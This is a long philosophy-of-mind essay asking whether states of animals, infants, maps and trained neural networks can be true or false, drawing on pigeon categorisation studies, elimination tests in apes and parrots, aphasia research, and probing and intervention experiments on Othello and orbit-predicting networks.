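Evans's requirement, known as the generality constraint, tests whether a thinker has such parts. Someone who can think "this mushroom is poisonous" and "that log is wet" must also be able to think "this mushroom is wet". The mushroom network fails the test, as the infant did. No part of R stands for the individual mushroom rather than its kind, so the network cannot keep track of the mushroom and characterise it differently.

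The network also cannot represent that a mushroom is *not* poisonous. The program prints "edible" when R is absent, but R would also be absent if the photograph showed a teapot on a dry table. People can distinguish denying that something is poisonous from having nothing to say about it. They can also reason from the denial. If they know that one of two mushrooms is poisonous and that this one isn't, they can conclude that the other one is.

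People can also entertain a proposition without endorsing it, as when they wonder about it or suppose it for the sake of argument. Someone who says "If this mushroom is poisonous, we should throw away the soup" has not said that the mushroom is poisonous. In the network, however, R always makes the program print "poisonous".

Stalnaker could accept all these observations. He could say that R is true or false, and that the network lacks the ability to do anything else with R's content. His opponents think that a system must have at least some of these abilities to have a proposition in mind. But maps show that a system can have some of these abilities without the others.

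### Maps

Churchland used road maps to argue that a representation can be accurate without being true. Camp thinks we can often call maps true or false, given what we are using them for, even though their structure is not propositional. If she is right, a representation can have a truth condition without being built like a sentence, and Churchland's analogy supports only the claim that some representations are not built like sentences.

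Camp describes propositional structure as joining a small number of separate parts, usually one or two at a time. It works for almost any subject matter. The parts play different roles, and the results can become parts of something larger, as when one sentence occurs inside another. On a map, by contrast, putting a marker at a location always means that a certain thing is there. A map cannot show that somebody in a red shirt is carrying a gun without also showing where that person is.

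In *Predication and cartographic representation*, the philosopher Michael Rescorla draws a similar conclusion from what a missing marker means. If a map has a symbol for mountains, leaving it off a place means that the place has no mountains, whereas the sentence "Ben Nevis is a mountain" does not imply that nothing else is one. Camp thinks this contrast is less sharp than Rescorla does. If she sketches the way to a party and marks a petrol station just before an important turn, nobody will conclude that there are no other petrol stations on the route.

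She relies more on what happens when someone corrects a map. A map of ten villages shows 45 distances between pairs of them, and moving one village changes nine of these distances at once. Someone who had written all 45 distances as sentences would have to correct nine of them separately and might miss some, leaving a list that contradicted itself. A map cannot have this fault, because a village cannot be in its new position relative to some neighbours and its old position relative to others.

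Maps have some of the abilities that the mushroom network lacks. A map that can show a pond in one place and a church in another can also show them with their positions swapped, so maps allow limited recombination. A map can also have content without anyone endorsing that content as true. Camp imagines running a chain of drugstores and drawing a map of where each kind of product should go. She first gives it to the workers as an order to obey. Once they have arranged the shelves, she gives copies to customers as a guide, and the map can now be true or false.

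Camp's argument concerns a restricted class of physical maps, and she leaves open what it implies about minds. But she says that a map in a brain or a computer need not be laid out in space. It has to represent a domain with a spatial or similar structure, and changing one element must automatically change its relations to the others. Churchland's activation spaces may meet the second requirement, because if further training moves the network's prototype for Mary, that prototype's distances from all the others change at the same time.

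### Can something be 90 per cent true?

Suppose a map shows 100 landmarks and puts 90 of them in the right place. We might call the map 90 per cent accurate, but the proposition that all 100 landmarks are where the map shows them is false. Crane relied on this difference to separate accuracy from truth.

Kalpokas would count the true propositions in the map, but the count depends on how precisely we read it. If every landmark is 50 metres out, none is exactly where the map shows it, so the map scores 0. If we take the map to show each position only to within 100 metres, it scores 100 per cent. It would be better to measure how far each landmark is from its position on the map, but we can measure the error in a statement too. Someone who says a village is 5 kilometres away when it is 5.1 has said something false but nearly right. Camp points out that we often judge books, which consist of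 sentences, for accuracy.

Degrees of accuracy are therefore a reason to measure how far a representation is from the facts, but they do not show that it lacks a truth condition. They also matter less for sorting than for mapping. The mushroom network sorted 95 per cent of the mushrooms in the first forest correctly, but each answer was either right or wrong, because each mushroom was either poisonous or edible.

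### Perceptions that assert nothing

Burge denies that perceptions are propositional, but he thinks their contents have a structure. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks every perception must have one element that picks out a particular thing and another that characterises it. The closest English equivalent is a phrase such as "that round plate". Although the phrase asserts nothing, it is wrong if the plate is oval.

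An opponent will reply that the perception is wrong in exactly the situations in which the sentence "That plate is round" is false. In Stalnaker's sense, the perception and the sentence have the same content. Burge must therefore say what the extra structure explains.

Schwarz thinks that Burge largely stipulates the structure of perceptual content. He asks whether a perception of a cloudy sky has one element for the whole sky or one for each cloud. He suspects that such elements belong to the vehicle and that the content is just the condition under which the perception is accurate. He also imagines a frog looking at a fly that someone secretly replaces with an identical-looking one. Burge says the content of the frog's perception would change, because perception is of particular things. Schwarz thinks we can decide whether it would only by finding out which answer gives a better theory of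 how the frog's perceptions work with its other states to produce its behaviour.

He gives another example that doesn't fit any simple division between perceptions and propositional beliefs. A jumping spider often loses sight of its prey while taking a roundabout route to it, yet still seems to represent where the prey is. Burge reserves belief for creatures capable of abstract reasoning, so he has to count the spider's state as a perception even when the spider cannot see the prey. It would be more natural to say that the spider has something like a map, which can outlast perception without being a belief structured like a sentence.

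The philosopher Ned Block separates perception from thought more sharply than Burge does. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he argues that perception is not propositional, does not involve concepts, and has an iconic format, like a picture. This conflicts with Stalnaker's view only if "propositional" refers to structure or format, because even a picture divides possible situations into those that fit it and those that do not.

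### Finding sentences in perception

So far, the case for a real difference has assumed that perception and animal thought lack sentence-like structure. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, argue that much of each has this structure. They defend the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Jerry Fodor made famous. It holds that thinking uses an internal code structured like a language. A creature could have such a code without being able to speak.

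Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe the code by six properties that tend to occur together. It has separate parts, and a part stays the same whatever role it plays, as *Mary* does in *Mary loves John* and *John loves Mary*. Its parts combine by predication. It has logical operators such as *not* and *or*. Its contents can be used in many kinds of inference, and they are abstract, so a state can represent something as a cup without representing how the cup looks. They find evidence of these properties in adults' perception of objects, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in computer models of how people learn. They accept that minds also use pictures, associations and processes like those of neural networks.

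Some of this evidence supports only part of the language-of-thought hypothesis. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite Fougnie and Alvarez (2011), who found that people's memories for different features of the same object could fail independently, which suggests that the features have separate representations. But a map can also lose one marker and keep the others, so the result does not distinguish sentences from maps. Evidence of logical operators would better distinguish the two, so the tests of logical inference in animals matter. In their reply to commentators, *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many specific empirical questions remain.

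If the hypothesis is right about animals, Churchland is wrong about more than terminology. If his octopus had an internal code of this kind, it might have propositional attitudes even in the demanding sense. But the hypothesis does not imply that every system that sorts things has such a code, and there is no sign that the mushroom network has one.

### Which differences a test could reveal

Whether we call R "false", "inaccurate" or "unsuccessful" is mostly a verbal choice. Once we agree that R meant *poisonous*, everyone accepts that it did not fit the 300 edible mushrooms on wet ground, and we predict the same behavior from the network whichever word we use. The choice between Stalnaker's propositions and structured ones is also partly verbal, because a state can have one kind of content without the other.

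Two disagreements are about more than words. One is over whether R has any content at all, and Hutto now denies that it does in basic minds. The other is over how a state's content is structured, and on this question different answers lead to different predictions.

| Test | Sentence-like states | Map-like states | A state that only sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a new combination of familiar things and properties | Can represent it, whatever the subject | Can represent it if it puts a thing in a position | Has no parts to recombine |
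| Learning that something is not the case | Can represent this and reason from it | Can usually show it only by leaving out a marker | Cannot distinguish it from finding nothing |
| Correcting one fact | Related facts may stay out of date | Relations to everything else on the map change at once | Has no related facts to correct |
| Considering a possibility without accepting it | Can suppose it or use it in an "if" sentence | Can do so if the creature can use the map in more than one way | Has the same effect every time |

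These predictions are about a representation together with the processes that use it. The psychologist John Anderson made this point in a dispute about mental images, and Camp agrees that we cannot identify a format from the representation alone. A creature that reads a map in a clever way might pass a test designed for sentences. For example, an animal that handles new combinations may be using either format. If it also reasons from what is *not* the case, without needing to give anything a location, it is more likely to have something like sentences.

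## What animals, infants and people without language show

Sorting is the easiest ability to test in a creature without language. An experimenter can reward the creature for responding to one kind of thing and then show it new examples. In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph contained people, and the birds also responded correctly to photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein and Loveland at first suggested that the birds learned so easily because they already had a concept of people. Dittrich and Adam (2010) are more cautious because the visual systems of birds and mammals have evolved separately for some 310 million years, so birds may not see photographs as we do.

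### Pigeons that sort photographs

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) trained eleven pigeons to pick out photographs of trees, water or one particular woman, with one category per bird. Each session had 80 slides, about half of which contained the target. Pecking at these sometimes brought food, while pecking at the others brought none and could keep the slide on the screen longer. After about 75 sessions, each bird had ten sessions with only new photographs. The researchers estimated the probability that a bird would peck faster at a photograph with the target than at one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The average was about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. Most of the birds correctly rejected a picture of celery and one of a vine on a wall, so they were probably not relying on greenness alone.

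Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images, so these experiments need new pictures to rule out memorization. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one of two buttons for each medical image. When they tested the birds on new images, they gave food whichever button a bird chose, so these trials could not teach it the right answers. The table shows how often the birds were right on the first day of testing.

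| What the pigeons sorted | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, benign or malignant | 87% | 85% |
| Mammograms with or without tiny calcium deposits | 83% | 69% |
| Masses on mammograms, benign or malignant | 71% | 50% |

The birds did about as well on new images of masses as they would have by guessing, which would give 50 per cent, so they had only memorised the images they were trained on. Even radiologists find these masses hard to classify. With the tissue samples, the birds had learned something that carried over to new samples. Another group could still sort new tissue samples, though less accurately, after Levenson and colleagues removed most differences in colour and brightness.

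Even success with new images does not show which property an animal is tracking. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of normal and abnormal hearts. Abnormal hearts contract less, and a computer program had marked the relevant chamber with a red patch to make its movement easier to see. The birds learned the task in 42 to 90 daily sessions and could then sort new videos that had the patch. When Orr and colleagues removed the patch from videos the birds already knew, the birds mostly chose "normal", whether the heart was normal or abnormal. Fading the patch gradually did not help. Twelve of the people who had learned the task with the patch also saw videos without it, and as a group they did better than chance.

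The pigeons relied on the red patch much as the mushroom network relied on wet ground. The patch was a better cue, because changes in its size showed how far the heart was contracting. But if we had described the birds as having learned to recognise abnormal hearts, we would have expected the wrong result when the patch disappeared.

In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) argue that pigeons learn such categories by a very simple process. Their model links regions of a space of possible stimuli to responses, and adjusts the links when a response is wrong. They compared it with pigeons that had learned to sort striped patches that differed in stripe width and tilt. In some tasks only one of these dimensions mattered, so a simple rule would have worked. In others the birds had to combine both. People learn the first kind of task much faster than the second, but pigeons learn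 both kinds at the same speed, a result *Categorization* also reports for two groups of eight birds.

The experimenters then changed the boundary between the categories. The pigeons stayed accurate on patches whose correct answer was unchanged, began near chance on unfamiliar patches, and began well below chance on patches whose answer had reversed. The model showed the same pattern. A bird that had discovered a new rule should have improved on all the patches at once.

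*Mechanisms of object recognition* describes an experiment that tests the role of errors more directly. Some pigeons first learned to give different responses to pictures of the same kind of object, so they had to learn about each picture separately. The experimenters then dropped half of the pictures and required the same response to all the remaining pictures of a kind. Birds that started at this second stage learned the category and could sort new pictures. Birds that had already learned the individual pictures had few errors left to correct, and did worse with new pictures.

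These findings fit an account of sorting without judgement, such as Churchland's. As his account would suggest, pigeons learn arbitrary groups of pictures much more slowly than groups that look alike, Wasserman et al. (2024) report in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*. The resemblance can be fairly abstract. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026), two pigeons categorised number correctly about 75 and 74 per cent of the time, and did about as well when the experimenters controlled for simpler visual cues. The pigeon experiments count against crediting the birds with rules, but they leave open whether the birds' states can be true or false, because a learning process that involves no propositions can still produce states with truth conditions in Stalnaker's sense.

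### Colours before colour words

Infants cannot follow instructions, so researchers often measure how long they look at things. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* describes how Skelton and colleagues tested infants aged four to six months. The researchers showed an infant one hue repeatedly, then introduced another. An infant that looks longer at the second hue is presumably treating it as new. Separate groups saw 13 different pairs of hues, and the results suggested that infants have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

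In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) measured brain activity in infants aged five to seven months. Activity towards the back and sides of the brain increased when a display alternated between green and blue, but not when it alternated between two greens just as far apart on a standard colour scale. In *Color categorization in infants*, Maule and Franklin (2019) suggest that the boundaries between infants' colour categories come from the early stages of colour vision, and that adult colour categories may later form around them.

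If vision alone supplied these colour categories, macaque monkeys should have them too, because their colour vision is almost the same as ours. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested four macaques in 209,456 trials. In each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc and, less than a second after it vanished, chose one of four colours by looking at it. The monkey received a reward only for an exact match. If monkeys have a category centred on a certain colour, their mistakes should tend towards that colour.

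The monkeys' mistakes seemed to cluster around a peach and a teal, but when Garside and colleagues compared models, uneven spacing of the 64 test colours explained this pattern better than shared categories did. A monkey will err towards teal more often if more of the available colours look similar on that side. One of the four monkeys had a category of its own, but they had none in common, whereas similar tests with people find four shared categories. Garside and colleagues conclude that the capacity to form colour categories may be innate but that sharing them requires something like language.

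They also point out that the infants in earlier studies were already several months old and had been exposed to their culture. Their worry about spacing may also apply to Kuriki and colleagues' experiment, since a green and a blue might look further apart than two greens separated by the same distance on the scale. But the infant and monkey results do not flatly contradict each other, because looking longer at a new colour is a different task from matching one from memory. Both sets of results concern where colour categories come from, but an infant could treat two blues alike without judging that either is blue.

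### Same and different

Recognising a relation seems to require more than responding to how things look. In a relational matching test, an animal might see a card with two circles and have to choose between a card with two squares and a card with a star and a cross. The two squares are correct because they match each other, as the circles do. If the first card has a circle and a triangle, the star and the cross are correct. None of the shapes on the first card appears on the others, so past rewards for choosing a certain shape don't help.

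Crows and amazon parrots have passed relational matching tests. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, argues that the birds must be aware of abstract relations and therefore have the concepts *same* and *different*. Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that crows passed after being trained only to match identical items, so they had not learned relational matching by being rewarded for it. But the birds may simply have matched cards by how uniform they look, since a card with two identical shapes looks more uniform than a card with two different ones. This would not require them to represent a relation between the shapes. This simpler explanation would be less plausible if the birds also passed tests in which the shapes match in one respect and differ in others.

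If Nelson is right, the birds can represent the same relation between new things, which is a limited form of the recombination that Evans required of thought. This is some evidence for structured contents, but it does not show that a bird can also deny or suppose that two things are the same.

### Choosing by elimination

Reasoning from what is not the case would be better evidence. In an experiment that Josep Call published in 2004, great apes had to find food hidden in one of two cups. Some apes chose correctly after learning only that the other cup was empty. They might have reasoned that since the food was in one of the cups and not in the empty one, it was in the other. But an ape that just avoided empty cups would have made the same choice.

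Shanti Mody and Susan Carey (2016) developed a test with four cups to separate these explanations. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. B must now contain a reward, whereas C and D each have an even chance of containing one. A child who only avoids the empty cup will choose B a third of the time. Children aged three to five chose B more often than this, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

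Irene Pepperberg and colleagues (2019) found that a grey parrot called Griffin passed the test. Control trials ruled out the possibility that he had learned from repeated rewards to choose the cup next to the empty one. Griffin had learned to use some English words, so he is not a clear case of a mind without language. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) reported that baboons with no language training passed a similar test.

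Bermúdez, who used success semantics for simpler animal beliefs, denies that animals without language can have logical concepts. As Nelson explains, Bermúdez thinks that using these concepts requires thinking about how the parts of a thought affect the truth of the whole, and that such thinking requires language. Nelson replies that this view makes inference too formal and conflicts with research on how people reason.

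The baboons could also have succeeded by using something like a mental map. Rescorla has suggested that an animal might reason this way by assigning probabilities to places on the map. At first, each of the four cups has a probability of 0.5. After the experimenter shows that A is empty, the probabilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C and D. An animal that updates its map correctly will choose B, even if it has no separate symbols for "or" and "not". This still requires much more than sorting, because information about one cup has to change what the animal expects of another. The test therefore gives some support for states that are true or false of the world, but it does not show that they are built like sentences.

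### Declining uncertain trials

Some experiments let an animal decline a trial. J. David Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a dolphin to distinguish a high tone from lower ones, and gave it a third response that moved it on to an easier trial. The dolphin mostly used this response when the tones were hard to tell apart, as if it knew it was unsure.

Reward history offers a simpler explanation. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025), four rats classified sounds as low or high, and four pigeons judged shades of grey. When the experimenters changed how often each stimulus occurred or how often correct answers earned food, the animals moved the point at which they switched from one response to the other, and ended up earning as much food as possible. The dolphin could likewise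 have learned that tones in a certain range rarely led to a reward, and treated "decline" as the best response to them.

Smith and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation with macaques in 2006. They delayed the feedback until the end of a block of trials and gave it out of order, so a monkey could not easily connect a reward with a particular stimulus. One monkey still declined the trials it found difficult. Robert Hampton (2001) used a different control. He showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them accept or decline a memory test before they could see the options. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline, and they declined more often when there had been no picture to remember. Nothing they could see when they chose looked difficult, so they must have been responding to something internal, such as the strength of a memory.

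These results support Bielecka and Miłkowski's view that a creature without language can register a problem with its own states. Davidson could again reply that a creature can do this without understanding that a memory may be false.

### Seeing or line of gaze

In a food-competition test that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on opposite sides of an enclosure. The experimenters placed food either in the open or behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. They then gave the subordinate a short head start, so that it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's behavior. A subordinate risks a beating if it takes food the dominant can see, and subordinates were more likely to go for food the dominant could not see.

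Buckner describes the deadlock that followed. One group of researchers holds that the subordinate represents what the dominant sees, and the other that it represents only the dominant's line of gaze, the line from the eyes or head to the nearest opaque object. When food is in the open, the dominant can see it and an unbroken line leads to it. Neither is true when food is behind the barrier, so both hypotheses predict the same choices. Dozens of experiments on about half a dozen species have not ended the dispute, and sceptics have rejected some of one another's proposals for a decisive experiment before anyone ran them.

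Suppose a dominant chimpanzee faces the food but is too distracted to notice it, and the subordinate stays away. The subordinate's state is false if it means that the dominant *sees* the food, but true if it means only that the dominant has a clear line of sight to it. The subordinate behaves the same way on either reading, just as the mushroom network's output was the same whether R meant *poisonous* or *wet ground*.

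We can use a theory of content to choose between the readings. An account like Shea's favours *seeing*, since the line of gaze mattered only because dominants compete for food they see. Dretske's strict requirement of perfect correlation would favour the line of gaze if the two did not always occur together during learning. Buckner concludes that the researchers disagree partly about what gives a state its content. More data of the same kind would therefore not settle the disagreement, and the food-competition test does not resolve any question about truth.

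### What an alarm call says about truth

Papineau thought the vervet monkey's eagle call could be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) explains a related idea, functional reference. On the original definition, a call functionally refers to eagles if monkeys make it specifically in response to eagles and hearing it is enough to make other monkeys respond appropriately. Vervets tend to respond appropriately to each alarm call even when there is no predator.

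Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer object that few animal calls meet this definition. Among vervets, only the males' calls fall clearly into three types. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino replies that human words such as "I" and "today" also depend on context, and that a weak correlation can be enough for a call to refer.

An example in Gasparri's *Animal metasemantics* (2025) casts doubt on the original definition. Josh, a nine-year-old boy, says "School is boring" whenever he is hungry and at no other time. His parents have noticed, so they make him food whenever they hear it, and would do so even if they heard only a recording. The sentence passes both tests for referring to Josh's hunger, but its meaning in English has nothing to do with hunger. A reliable signal can therefore be useful to its audience without having the meaning of a sentence about what it signals.

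Some linguists nevertheless describe monkey calls with the tools they use for human sentences, including truth conditions. Others prefer to say that a call is "applicable" in some situations and not in others. Gasparri thinks replacing "true" with "applicable" changes more than it seems to. Suppose monkeys have one call for eagles and a general call for predators, but never use the general call for eagles. If the calls have truth conditions, the general call is true whenever the eagle call is, because eagles are predators. But the general call does not seem applicable when there is an eagle. A linguist can say that monkeys avoid it then because it is less informative, but in that case "applicable" and "true" are not interchangeable.

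As a possible repair, he suggests comparing the call to a shout of "Predator!" rather than to a whole sentence. The call would bring predators to mind without predicating anything of them, and would lead a listener to think that a predator was near. It could be appropriate or inappropriate, but not true or false. Stalnaker could reply that the shout still fits some situations and not others. The monkeys' behaviour is compatible with both descriptions, so it does not settle the dispute.

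A call with parts might be closer to a sentence. Campbell's monkeys use the call *hok* for threats in the trees, such as eagles, and add *-oo* when the disturbance may be harmless. Some researchers have called *-oo* a suffix, but Gasparri doubts that this explains any more than calling it "a regular ending that changes the call's content".

Nelson thinks some calls even amount to commitments in Brandom's sense. Chimpanzees make a pant grunt to acknowledge another's higher rank. Others can draw conclusions from the grunt, and can hold a chimpanzee responsible for making it or failing to make it. This is closer to a claim than the parrot's "That's red". But a pant grunt may be more like a bow than a statement, since a chimpanzee can submit to another without describing their ranks.

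### Losing language and never having had it

People with global aphasia have lost nearly all ability to speak and understand language, usually because of a stroke. Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2021) showed two people with this condition drawings of one character doing something to another. In some drawings, the characters had swapped roles, which made the event implausible. Both people did very badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they judged whether the drawings were plausible almost as well as healthy people did. This required them to tell who was acting from who was being acted on, as we do when we distinguish *Bob loves Mary* from *Mary loves Bob*. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) similarly found that three men with severe aphasia could do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers mattered, although they could not use word order to understand sentences.

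Brain imaging suggests that much of thought is separate from language. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic problems and many other demanding tasks. Ivanova and colleagues found that these areas also respond to drawings of events, though less strongly than to sentences. But people with severe damage to these areas could still judge the drawings, so the task apparently didn't require this activity.

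This is better evidence for propositional thought without language than anything the pigeons did, because the contents have parts with different roles and the task is to judge whether something makes sense. It counts against the idea that such thoughts must be sentences of a spoken language. But all these people had used language for decades before they lost it, so Davidson could say that they needed it to become capable of such thoughts, even if they no longer need it to have them.

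People who never had a language would be a better test, but they are rare. Deaf children whose families do not sign usually invent gestures of their own, so they are not entirely without language either. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up using an early form of a new sign language with few signs for mental states. These adults did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and their predictions had improved. Learning to talk about beliefs therefore seems to help people reason about them. But the adults had held jobs and managed their daily lives before they learned these signs, so they presumably already had true and false beliefs of their own.

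## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, change any activation and run the same input again. This lets them investigate whether an internal state tracks how things are or only helps the network score well, which they cannot determine from the score alone. Nobody can inspect a chimpanzee this way to see whether it represents what a rival sees or only the rival's line of gaze.

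### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually begin with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some feature of the world from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

prediction = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations. The probe learns the a's and b from examples, while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe also does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the feature.

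That information may have been obvious from the input. Suppose we probe the mushroom network for poison in the first forest. A probe that used only R would be right 95 per cent of the time, but so would a person who looked only at the ground. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows:

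share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here the floor is 0.95. If the ceiling is 1, the probe recovers (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05, or nothing.

Garg applied this test to several well-known results. Earlier researchers had used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a language model's activations, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A program given only the words of the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent, so the probes' accuracy was little evidence of anything inside the model. Probes for the locations of places around the world gave stronger evidence. The letters in the places' names accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in their coordinates, and the probes recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the rest.

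A probe's score can also fall without the network's states getting any worse. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The probe's score for a quantity needed in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the networks' errors rose at least twelvefold. But the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data were less informative, and the probe still achieved about the same share of it. Churchland can explain the mushroom network's lower score in the second forest in much the same way.

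Even information that goes beyond the floor may have no effect on what a network does. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tested language models trained to plan how to stack blocks. Probes could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones in problems with up to five more blocks than the training problems, even in models that did badly on another measure of the same ability.

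To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing the activations and watching the output. If we switched R on for a mushroom on dry ground and the program then printed "poisonous", we would know that R affects the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only predict a network's outputs from those whose steps also match the network's internal steps. Interventions help to identify the second kind. But we still would not know whether R meant *poisonous* or *wet ground*, because the printed word would change in either case.

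### A game board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million random but legal games. The network was given only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another network, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

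*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Li and colleagues' next finding to a grid of seeds. If a creature had been calling out legal moves in your game, and you found two kinds of seeds beside it laid out to show the current position, you would suspect that it was using them to keep track. You could check by swapping one seed for the other kind and listening to the next call.

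Li and colleagues did the equivalent. A probe with a hidden layer got the state of 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They then altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's preferred moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In positions that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are a particularly good test because the network cannot have learned its responses to them from examples.

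Linear probes at first failed to recover the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the probes were trained to distinguish black from white, whereas the network represents whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Its code for a black disc therefore reverses at every move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly. Adding the direction for "mine" to the activations changed a disc's owner in the network's representation, and the network's moves changed to match.

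Garg's test supports this version of the result. A program that recorded who had placed each disc but never turned any over was correct for 80 per cent of the squares, so the linear probe for black and white, at 74 per cent, gave no evidence that the network tracked flips. When the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours", the program scored 81 per cent and the probe 99 per cent, which shows that the network had computed the effects of the flips.

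The internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Altering the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so the network probably has more than one way of finding correct moves.

### The board or the legal moves?

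In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that have learned Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and looked at how the networks labelled the rest. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to two move sequences that led to the same position, and often give different labels to different positions.

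A network of the same general design as Li and colleagues' scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An identical network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello had therefore not given the network a general tendency to rely on the state of the board. The trained networks were more likely to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained some networks to predict the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the true boards.

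These findings are consistent with the intervention results, because information about the board can guide a network's moves even if the network does not use it for other tasks. But the findings make it harder to say what the states represent. If two boards allow the same moves, training does not penalize the network for confusing them, so "board" may be too specific a description of what it learned to distinguish.

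### Textures, backgrounds and invisible patterns

Shortcut learning was easy to demonstrate in image networks. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that named one of the two, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time and a standard network about 22 per cent. Sara Beery and colleagues had found in 2018 that an image program could recognise cows in pastures but miss them on beaches.

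These results no longer describe all image networks. Geirhos and colleagues raised their network's figure to about 81 per cent by training it on pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture a poor guide to the label. In 2023, a much larger network from Google reached about 87 per cent. Whether a network tracks shape thus depends on its training and size. A network that relies on texture may do so because texture predicted the labels well enough in training.

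Changes too small for people to see can cause a network to make errors. In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) discusses a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after such a change. Fodor's disjunction problem arises here too, since the network made no error if its gibbon state means *gibbon, or picture altered in this way*. Poldrack replies that we know the network was trained to label objects correctly, so "gibbon" was certainly wrong.

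This explains what is wrong with the label but doesn't identify which internal state was wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such invisible patterns can reliably predict the labels of ordinary photographs. The network's earlier layers may therefore have correctly detected a pattern typical of gibbon photographs, just as R may have been correct about the ground.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

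Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's explanation. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

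They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The m's are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already relied on these quantities should have needed few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, so distance had no effect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

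Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned which bins were close together. Without a good representation of position, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

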